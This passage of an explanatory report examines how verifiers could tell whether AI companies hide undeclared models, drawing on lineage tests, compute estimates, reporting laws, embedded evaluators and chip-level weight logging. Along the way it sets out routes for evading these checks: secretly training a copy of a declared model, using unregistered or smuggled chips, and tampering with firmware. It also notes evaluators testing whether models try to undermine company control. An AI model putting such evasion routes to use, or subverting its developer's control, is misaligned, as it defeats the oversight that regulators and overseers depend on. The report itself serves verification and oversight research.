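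Both kinds of test still have several gaps. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods compare models two at a time, so mapping a large public collection would take millions of comparisons. The methods also mostly assume that a model has a single parent, although developers now often merge several models by averaging their weights. They add that anyone using these tests will have to allow for false alarms and missed cases. None of the technical reports they examined for ten widely downloaded model families mentioned methods for tracing a model's origin.

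### Why the test needs a reference model

All these methods need something to compare the suspect with. Zhang and Zhu and colleagues use the weights of both models, and Nikolić and colleagues use answers from both. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that needs only ordinary text from the suspect but also needs the source model's scores for each possible next token.

The company that declares three models and hides a fourth might have made its second declared model by training the hidden one further. A verifier compares the second model with every published model and finds no match. The result would be the same if the company had trained the second model from scratch, so it doesn't show whether the fourth exists. To find the link, the verifier would need a copy of the fourth model, and having that copy would already prove that the declaration was incomplete.

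However, the declared models can serve as references for each other. The 21 models that Zhu and colleagues tested descended from six originals, so only 15 of the 69 related pairs consisted of an original and its descendant. The other 54 were pairs of descendants, which the test identified as related without using the original's weights. If our company built two declared models from the hidden one and claimed to have trained each from scratch, the test would show that they were related. That unexpected match would be a clue that the declaration was false, like the mismatch between plutonium and waste in North Korea.

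The verifier would then have to work out why. The company might have built one declared model from the other, which would make the declaration incorrect but would not require a fourth model. Or it might have started two separate training runs from the same random weights. Zhang found that two small models with the same starting weights matched despite being trained on different data, while models with different starting weights did not match even when trained on the same data. The company could support this innocent explanation by revealing how it generated the starting weights, so that the verifier could regenerate them and compare.

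A careful company could avoid the problem by building only one declared model from the hidden one. It could also finish a declared model first, then copy it and secretly train the copy. The declared model would contain no sign of this, because training the copy does not change the original.

Lineage tests become much more useful once a hidden model leaks. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2. If a whistleblower gave a verifier an undeclared model, the verifier could check whether it was related to any of the company's declared models. This would help to establish whose model it was, but the verifier would still have depended on the whistleblower to find it.

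### What a teacher leaves behind

A developer can also distill a hidden model, which means training another model (the student) on text written by the hidden one (the teacher). The student can start from its own random weights, so there is no reason to expect its units to line up with the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, so their test is not designed to detect distillation. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the cases that research on model origins has neglected.

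Traces are more likely to appear in the student's output. The student may use the teacher's common phrases, repeat its unusual mistakes, or even give the teacher's name when asked what it is. These clues are weak when the teacher is well known, because the internet contains a lot of text from popular chatbots and a developer may have collected some by accident. Zhang describes how a teacher's owner can get better evidence by training the model to give random-looking answers to random-looking questions that nobody else would ask. If another model gives the same answers, coincidence is very unlikely. But a student would learn these answers only if they affected the text it trained on, and Casper and colleagues warn that distillation can remove marks planted this way.

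In September 2026, the United States accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Such an accusation can rest on evidence other than the student's weights. The alleged teachers had known owners, who could search their records for accounts that had sent suspiciously large or systematic sets of questions, and could compare the student's answers with the teacher's. When the teacher is hidden, only the company under inspection has those records and that model.

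An analyst might still suspect an unknown teacher if two of the declared models made the same strange mistake and it appeared in no public model or known text. The two models would probably have a common source, but the mistake alone would not show whether that source was a hidden model or, for example, a batch of exercises that the company bought from a contractor. Even if it was a model, the mistake would not identify it. The analyst could ask the company where the relevant training text came from, and an evasive answer would be informative.

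### Estimating the computing behind a model

A model's size and ability might also reveal that its developer used more computing than it declared. The number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, needed to train a language model is roughly

training computing = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

For each token in training, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to change the weights. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a mixture of experts, the calculation includes only the weights used for each token. If the model uses a quarter of its weights, training takes about a quarter of the FLOP calculated from all of them.

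An analyst with a model's weights can count them exactly but cannot count the training tokens, because a file of 70 billion weights is the same size after one trillion tokens as after 15 trillion. The best clue is the model's performance, since a model trained on very little text usually performs poorly. Suppose a company declares 5 trillion tokens for its 70-billion-weight model, which would take 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model performs as well as others of its size that trained on 15 trillion. The company may have left out 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or two-thirds of the training.

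The developer may also have chosen better text or found a more efficient way to train. Either could let it reach the same ability with a third of the tokens, and developers are always looking for such improvements. A company that has found one may have commercial reasons not to explain it. Comparisons with other developers' models are therefore a poor guide to how much training a leading developer needed.

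Huawei reported training Pangu, whose origin is disputed, on 13 trillion tokens. If Huawei started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some of Pangu's ability came from Alibaba's earlier computing, which a calculation based on Huawei's token count would leave out. A hidden ancestor or teacher model would have the same effect. Surprising ability is a reason to ask more questions, but it has too many possible explanations to show that a company has a hidden model.

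### How weights compare with plutonium as evidence

Inspectors in North Korea could date declared plutonium by its radioactive decay, but model weights have no comparable property that shows their age. How much ability a given amount of training produces changes whenever someone finds a better method, and the developer under inspection may know about the improvement before the verifier does.

Lineage tests rely on the highly dependable fact that the units in two models will not line up if their developers started from independent random weights, whatever data they used. A verifier can use this only to tell whether two particular models share a history, not to date either model or find out how many others a company has trained.

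North Korea's undeclared campaigns also left traces in a declared building, but AI training runs can share a building, and even the same chips, without leaving traces in each other's weights. One model affects another only if the developer passes something between them, such as weights or training text. If the company trained its fourth model from separate random weights on public text, and never used it to make the other three, the weights of those three could be exactly what they would have been without it.

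## Models used only inside companies: reporting laws and resident evaluators

Leading developers do keep models like the fourth one in the example. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one it calls only "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using both "heavily", and Anthropic had found Model 2 noticeably better at many internal tasks. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

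Other models stay internal only temporarily. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic's description of how staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while it was still being trained. Earlier, OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

Outsiders cannot run a lineage test on Model 2 because they do not have its weights. They rely on what Anthropic chooses to report or is legally required to report.

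### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to follow them. The table compares what these rules require for internal models, assuming for now that the EU's rules cover them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
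|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a company with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose a "systemic risk" |
| Content | A summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | A similar summary | A notice that the model has met the threshold, and a report that includes how the company has used the model |
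| Timing | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months | The notice within two weeks, the report by the time of release |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Means of catching an omission | Penalties for false or misleading statements | Penalties for false or misleading statements | Power to demand information, examine models and fine companies for incomplete answers |

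The state laws do not require companies to list their models. A company with four internal models could send California an accurate summary of its risk assessments without saying how many models it had assessed, leaving officials no list to check against other information. A company that leaves a dangerous model out of its assessments may be making a misleading statement, but officials would have to learn that the model exists before they could identify the omission.

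The EU's rules come closer to requiring a declaration that could omit a model, because a company must notify the Commission of each model that meets the threshold. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has notified, it can designate the model itself. A panel of independent experts can also alert it to a suspected risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that answers a request for information with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" material. The Commission can use these powers to deal with an omission, but it needs some reason to do so, and the Act does not provide for inspectors to look for models that nobody has mentioned.

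The thresholds also determine which models a company may legally leave out. A model with 200 billion weights, all used for every token, takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens. That is above the EU's threshold but little more than a third of California's. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

Officials can also learn about an internal model from incident reports. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. If an undeclared model caused the incident, an honest report would reveal the model. But this works only after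 something has gone wrong, and only if the company is willing to report it.

### The dispute over the EU Act

Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the EU's duties reach a model that never leaves the company. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and it is unclear whether a company that only uses a model internally has done so.

The case for including internal models rests first on the Act's rules for AI systems, meaning the software built around models. These rules apply when a company puts a system "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that guide interpretation, if a company builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. A further argument is that the Act can apply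 to a system run elsewhere if people use its output in the EU.

The case against relies mainly on two exceptions. One exempts models and systems that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The other exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The recital also exempts a model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

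Model 2 is hard to classify under these criteria. Staff at Anthropic, which sells AI models, used it for coding. If some of that code goes into products, research is hardly the model's sole purpose, and the work may well be essential to a service for others. But Anthropic could argue that it was using an experimental model to develop its next one, which is research in any ordinary sense. The case for coverage seems stronger for models that staff use every day than for those a company is only testing.

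If the company later sells the model in the EU, the dispute is mostly about when the duties start, because they apply on release at the latest. If the company never releases the model, as Anthropic intends with Model 2, the outcome determines whether the company has to report the model at all.

### Which disclosures would help to show that a list is complete

Even a law that clearly covers internal use specifies little about what the company should disclose. Charnock and colleagues proposed 15 questions for developers to answer about their internal models, in four groups: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They designed the questions to help outsiders judge the risks, but a few of the answers could also help expose a model the company has not declared.

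The most useful question about capabilities is how each internal model relates to the company's public ones. Suppose the company says its second model is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. If the earlier model is not on the list, the list may be incomplete, and a verifier with the weights could test the stated relationship. A verifier learns nothing about an unlisted model from benchmark scores. A description of how far internal models are ahead of public ones is only slightly more useful, because the company can describe its listed models accurately and leave its strongest one off the list.

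Charnock and colleagues also ask what share of the company's internal inference (the computing used to run models, as opposed to training them) goes to internal models. A percentage would not reveal a hidden model. Suppose a company uses 100 million chip-hours a month, with 30 million going to public models, 50 million to its listed internal models and 20 million to a hidden one. If it ignores the hidden model, it will report 37.5% for public models and 62.5% for internal ones, which add up to 100%. If it had to report chip-hours, it would give a total of 80 million, and a verifier who knew that the chips had run for 100 million hours could ask about the missing 20 million. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies worried about secrecy could publish summaries and privately give auditors or regulators the detailed figures, which this check would need.

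The questions about usage cover which tasks internal models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If a company says that internal models write training data, a verifier can ask which model wrote each batch. The answers would partly close the gap in training transcripts, which can list a text without recording that a hidden model wrote it. The level of autonomy and the share of changes reviewed do not help, although the review records might name a model that is missing from the list.

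Two of the safety questions are about how the company has tested its safeguards and how its models score in tests for misalignment, and they cover only the models it has disclosed. The third is about what safeguards are in place, such as logs of what each model does. The existence of these logs is no evidence that the company has disclosed every model, but a verifier who could read them might find an undisclosed one, provided that the company logs every model it runs.

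In the governance group, the lists of forbidden uses and of behaviour the company watches for do not help. A verifier can use information about who has access to the internal models to decide whom to interview, and staff could report an omission through a good complaints channel. The last question, about how the company reviews its practices, would help only if an auditor had compared the list of models with other records.

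Charnock and colleagues considered asking more directly how many internal deployments were active at one time and how long each had lasted, but left this off the final list because they judged it a lower priority than what the models do and how the company monitors them. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand the risks of known models. For judging whether a declaration is complete, the number of deployments would be among the most valuable items, because later evidence can contradict it. Inspectors found North Korea's claim of a single plutonium campaign useful for this reason.

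Asking for the number would add little work. Charnock and colleagues expect that a company would have to compile an inventory of its internal models anyway to answer their other questions, and it could give that inventory privately to a regulator. But their definition covers only models that do important internal work, such as AI research or writing training data. The inventory would omit a finished model that nobody was using for such work, even if the company could start using it the next day.

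They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify any of these reports. They also think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because published reports leave a written record that regulators can use later. That record would help prove a violation once a hidden model was discovered, but it would not help anyone discover the model. Requiring companies to deposit copies of their weights with a verifier would not be enough either, since the verifier would hold only the models that companies had deposited.

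### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Developers have recently begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, explains why evaluators want this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst accidents could happen months earlier, while staff are already using the model. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use.

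METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had tried a limited form of access earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. Outsiders could not otherwise have examined these models. However, a company that wanted to hide its best model could have given METR its second best and described it as the most capable.

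In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way it trains them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or reveal trade secrets, including details of its computing and training. The evaluators are supposed to see that information and publish their conclusions.

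Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto their conclusions.

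The terms had been stricter shortly before, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but did not use it, and removed nothing. Evaluators who see only a company's own report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they have little chance of noticing a model that the report leaves out.

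*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has since published its most critical findings, which suggest that the ties have not stopped it from publishing criticism. The point about authority still stands, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas the IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement.

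### What METR found with inside access

In its most detailed investigation, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. According to METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data included training metrics, the computing used for different kinds of training, and benchmark scores for internal models.

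To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

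An estimate like this depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate, made before the newest internal models could be included, was about 1.7. If Anthropic had left its strongest internal model out of the data, METR's figure would probably have been too low, and METR might have misjudged the pace of progress even if every score it received was accurate.

Readers cannot examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could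 not discuss. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) points out that the removed material included the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and had not seen the full version either.

These terms would matter if an evaluator came across an undeclared model. The existence of an unreleased model is non-public information, so the terms would have let Anthropic remove any description of it. METR could have told readers that something important was missing, but perhaps could not have said what it was.

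Inside access did let METR correct a public statement. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also received the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

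METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the August report had understated the acceleration. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk.

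The public sentence was close to literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the company's doubt. Someone outside the company could not have known this. METR found the omission by comparing a public document with a private one that Anthropic had handed over. The discovery is therefore better evidence of METR's ability to check what a company has written than of its ability to find a model that appears in neither document.

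### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four assessors, whose assignments are narrower than he suggested: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which OpenAI is embedding evaluators. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities and examine snapshots and monitoring records, though in the first phase only those from that run. It may also test OpenAI's monitoring system. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour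 such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Apollo's assignment covers more of OpenAI's internal use of AI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, both in training and while staff use them. OpenAI will provide "selected" public and unreleased models and snapshots for the first stage. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

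Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. For example, if an engineer mentioned a model that Apollo had never heard of, Apollo would have to find separate evidence of the model or ask OpenAI to confirm that it exists. If OpenAI declined, Apollo might end up reporting only that the company had declined to confirm a statement.

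Critics think the restrictions go too far. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

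Internal messages would be especially useful for finding an omitted model. Engineers who use a model every day are likely to mention it, and deleting every mention from years of messages would be much harder than leaving the model off a list.

### Whether anyone looked for omitted models

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have asked an evaluator to confirm that the company had disclosed all its models. METR's task at Anthropic was to measure acceleration. At OpenAI, the assessors are to examine particular runs, tests and selected models. An assessor could complete any of these assignments without asking how many other models the company has.

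Yet Apollo will need some of this information. One claim it will assess is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", which covers every model that staff use. If OpenAI left one out, Apollo could correctly find that the others had behaved well even though the missing one had not. To support the claim fully, Apollo would need evidence that it knew about every model in internal use, which the selection it receives from OpenAI cannot provide.

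Resident evaluators could still find a hidden model by accident, so d, their chance of exposing one, may be above zero. If an evaluator with broad access to a company's tools and staff had a 50% chance of finding one, a clean report would lower the chance of a hidden model from 20% to about 11%. Nobody has measured d, and it is probably close to zero for an assessor who can see only one training run.

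The companies could give evaluators something like the complementary access of nuclear inspectors, who can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at two hours' notice. An evaluator could then ask for the records of any computing cluster and compare the models running there with the company's inventory. This would make it much harder to hide a model that hundreds of staff use. It would be less effective against a small team that kept its model on separate machines, if the company had not told the evaluators about them.

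## A proposal to sample model weights from the chips themselves

Evaluators inside a company still see only the models and records that the company lets them see. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips log pieces of whatever model they are training, and that inspectors themselves pick chips at random and ask the developer to account for the logs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit, who also worked with Choi and Duvenaud on the transcript tests, says the design has several unsolved problems.

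### How a chip's log could expose a hidden run

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights among many chips. Each chip holds a part called a shard, which changes with every training update. Under Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would interrupt the chip's work at random moments and copy the shard to the developer's own storage. It would also compute a hash of the shard and keep that hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each copy.

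The verifier needs only the hash. When inspectors read a hash from a chip, the developer has to produce the matching shard and a training transcript that leads to it. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different training run would almost certainly not produce the same shard. The two sides would then test the transcript on a cluster they both trust, for example by repeating parts of the training.

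Suppose the company with four models trained all of them on chips that log in this way, and the inspectors find a hash from the fourth. None of the three declared transcripts accounts for it. The company can hand over the fourth transcript, admitting that its declaration was incomplete, or forge one and risk failing the tests. It can also refuse to answer, which Shavit, like a financial auditor, would treat as a sign of guilt.

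As Shavit describes it, this approach proves that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. If a chip was doing permitted training at some random moment, it was not working on a forbidden model at that moment. Clearing one chip is weak evidence, but a large forbidden run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a big enough random sample would very probably include one of them. Shavit acknowledges that transcripts alone could not support this reasoning.

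Inspectors would sample from a list of chips instead of the developer's list of models. The verifier can compile the chip list from manufacturing and sales records.

### How many chips the inspectors need

The number of chips to inspect in each period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T.

The symbols mean:

- s: the number of chips that inspectors check in each monitoring period
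- p: the chance of catching the run that the verifier wants to achieve
- H: the size of the run, in FLOP
- a: the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- T: the length of the training run, in days
- C: the total number of chips from which inspectors draw their sample
- f: the average number of snapshots that a chip logs per day
- Tm: the length of a monitoring period, in days

Suppose a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is hidden among 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Shavit assumes that each H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, and that training uses this full capacity. The run therefore needs about 114,600 chip-days. If it lasts 30 days, it occupies about 3,820 chips, or 3.8% of the total.

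A chip that took part may not have logged anything. With f at 0.1, it logs a snapshot every ten days on average, and the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence. For inspectors to have a 90% chance of finding some, the chance that all s chips turn out clean must be no more than 10%:

(1 − 0.0363)^s ≤ 0.1.

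This gives s of about 62 chips a month, or 758 a year. Shavit's table has 771 a year, apparently because it uses the approximation log(1 − x) ≈ −x. For the same case, the IAEA's formula for sampling containers gives about 63 a month.

If the company with four models had trained the fourth in such a run, the inspectors' d would be 90%. A clean result would lower the chance of a hidden model from 20% to about 2.4%, whereas lineage tests on the other three models might leave it at 20%.

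However, this guarantee does not cover a run that slightly exceeds the limit. Snapshots from before the run reaches H look the same as those from a permitted run that stopped early, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. A verifier who wants to catch runs of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has to set H to half that figure, which raises the sample to about 126 chips a month.

A developer gains little by training more slowly on fewer chips. If it spreads the run in the example over 300 days, it needs only 382 chips, but the inspectors have ten monthly chances to pick one of them, so their overall chance of success is still nearly 90%. Using more chips for a shorter time does not help either, because the run produces the same number of snapshots and leaves them on more chips.

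### Larger runs and larger stocks of chips

The required sample size depends mainly on the share of the chips that the run occupies. The table gives the approximate number of H100s that inspectors would have to check each month for a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run.

| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 450,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, from 2020) | 2,000 | 9,000 | 200,000 |
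| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP (the example above) | 62 | 284 | 6,340 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 5 | 27 | 627 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Too few chips for the run | 2 | 62 |

The middle column reflects the size of today's largest installations. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* equates 450,000 advanced chips with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. For a run at California's current threshold, inspectors would need to check about 27 of those chips a month, fewer than in Shavit's example because the run is ten times larger and the stock only 4.5 times larger. With newer chips three times as fast as an H100, the run would occupy a third as many chips, and inspectors would need to check about 84 a month.

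The right-hand column matters if several companies might each lend a few chips to a shared run, perhaps because their government told them to. Inspectors would then have to treat all the chips in a country, or in the world, as one stock. Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. He guessed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 23. Tripling the stock to 30 million chips would triple the number of inspectors.

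The proposal cannot realistically catch small training runs. To catch one the size of GPT-3's, inspectors would have to check 200,000 out of 10 million chips a month. A developer could also make a dangerous model by training an existing one a little further, which might take far less computing than any threshold in the table.

### Whether every chip is on the register

All these figures assume that C covers every chip the developer could use. Shavit proposes a directory that records the owner of each AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough to train AI efficiently. Monitors could count the chips there and follow them through packaging and sale, and whoever last held a missing batch would be responsible for it. When inspecting a chip, the verifier would also check its serial number to confirm that the owner had not secretly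 sold it.

No such directory covers the chips already in circulation. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. These chips have many buyers, but a small share of the chips would be enough to train a large model. Under Shavit's assumptions, about 12,900 H100s, less than 3% of the smuggled total, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Real training is less efficient and might need two or three times as many.

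Inspectors cannot find a training run on unregistered chips by sampling registered ones. If a company hiding a model is equally likely to have trained it on registered or unregistered chips, the chance of detecting it (d) falls from 90% to 45%, and the chance of a hidden model after a clean result rises from 2.4% to 12%.

The United States is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would track some chips to stop smuggling. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named it as one of three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill.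 Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three such bills. Congress had not yet passed the package or released its text.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. An earlier amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism that permits location verification. The newer text is looser, since the mechanism could be an inspection of the buyer's site, a statement from the company, or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

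The last option uses response times to check a chip's location. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km away. The chip signs the reply with a secret key to prove its identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

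The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees in its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* that the method is feasible if physical inspectors follow up its leads, but finds significant shortcomings that lawmakers have mostly overlooked. It recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, which would be a step towards Shavit's directory.

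Even so, the law would fall well short of a full register. It would cover exported chips but not those that stay in the United States, where several leading developers train their models. It would probably do little about chips that have already been smuggled. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors have short-notice access for the same reason. Above all, a tracking signal shows only a chip's location, not what it has been computing.

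### Whether the chips would keep honest logs

A developer might replace the firmware with a version that logs nothing. To prevent this, the chip must run only firmware that the chipmaker has signed, and the chipmaker must sign only versions that keep logs. The chip also needs protection against reinstalling older firmware and an identity number that nobody can change. Some of this technology exists. Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to build Caliptra into their chips. Caliptra is an open security design, so outsiders can check it for hidden weaknesses.

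The developer keeps the chips in its own building for years, and security researchers generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat such protections. Shavit therefore relies on inspectors to notice the damage. Most physical attacks leave marks that would be very hard to hide, and special packaging could make them more obvious. Finding a tampered chip would catch the developer as surely as finding a forbidden snapshot. Inspectors would have more trouble if the chipmaker was helping the developer, because the official firmware might contain a secret way to turn off the logs. A government inspecting a rival that makes its own chips would have to take this possibility seriously.

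*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger protection, in which each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processors could exchange signed messages and together certify, for example, that a model's training used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. They could even certify that a particular set of chips had never trained a model above a compute threshold.

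That certificate would cover every chip in the set, so the result would no longer depend on which chips inspectors happened to sample. It would still give no information about chips outside the set.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that developers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, the American chip industry is still arguing about whether it can report a chip's location. Logging weights reliably against a hostile government is much harder, and the Chip Security Act would not require it.

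### Telling training from other work

The firmware has to detect when a chip is training a model and locate the weights in its memory. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to distinguish it from training. Until someone finds one, the owner would have to be allowed to exempt some chips from logging, and the verifier's conclusion would apply only to the others.

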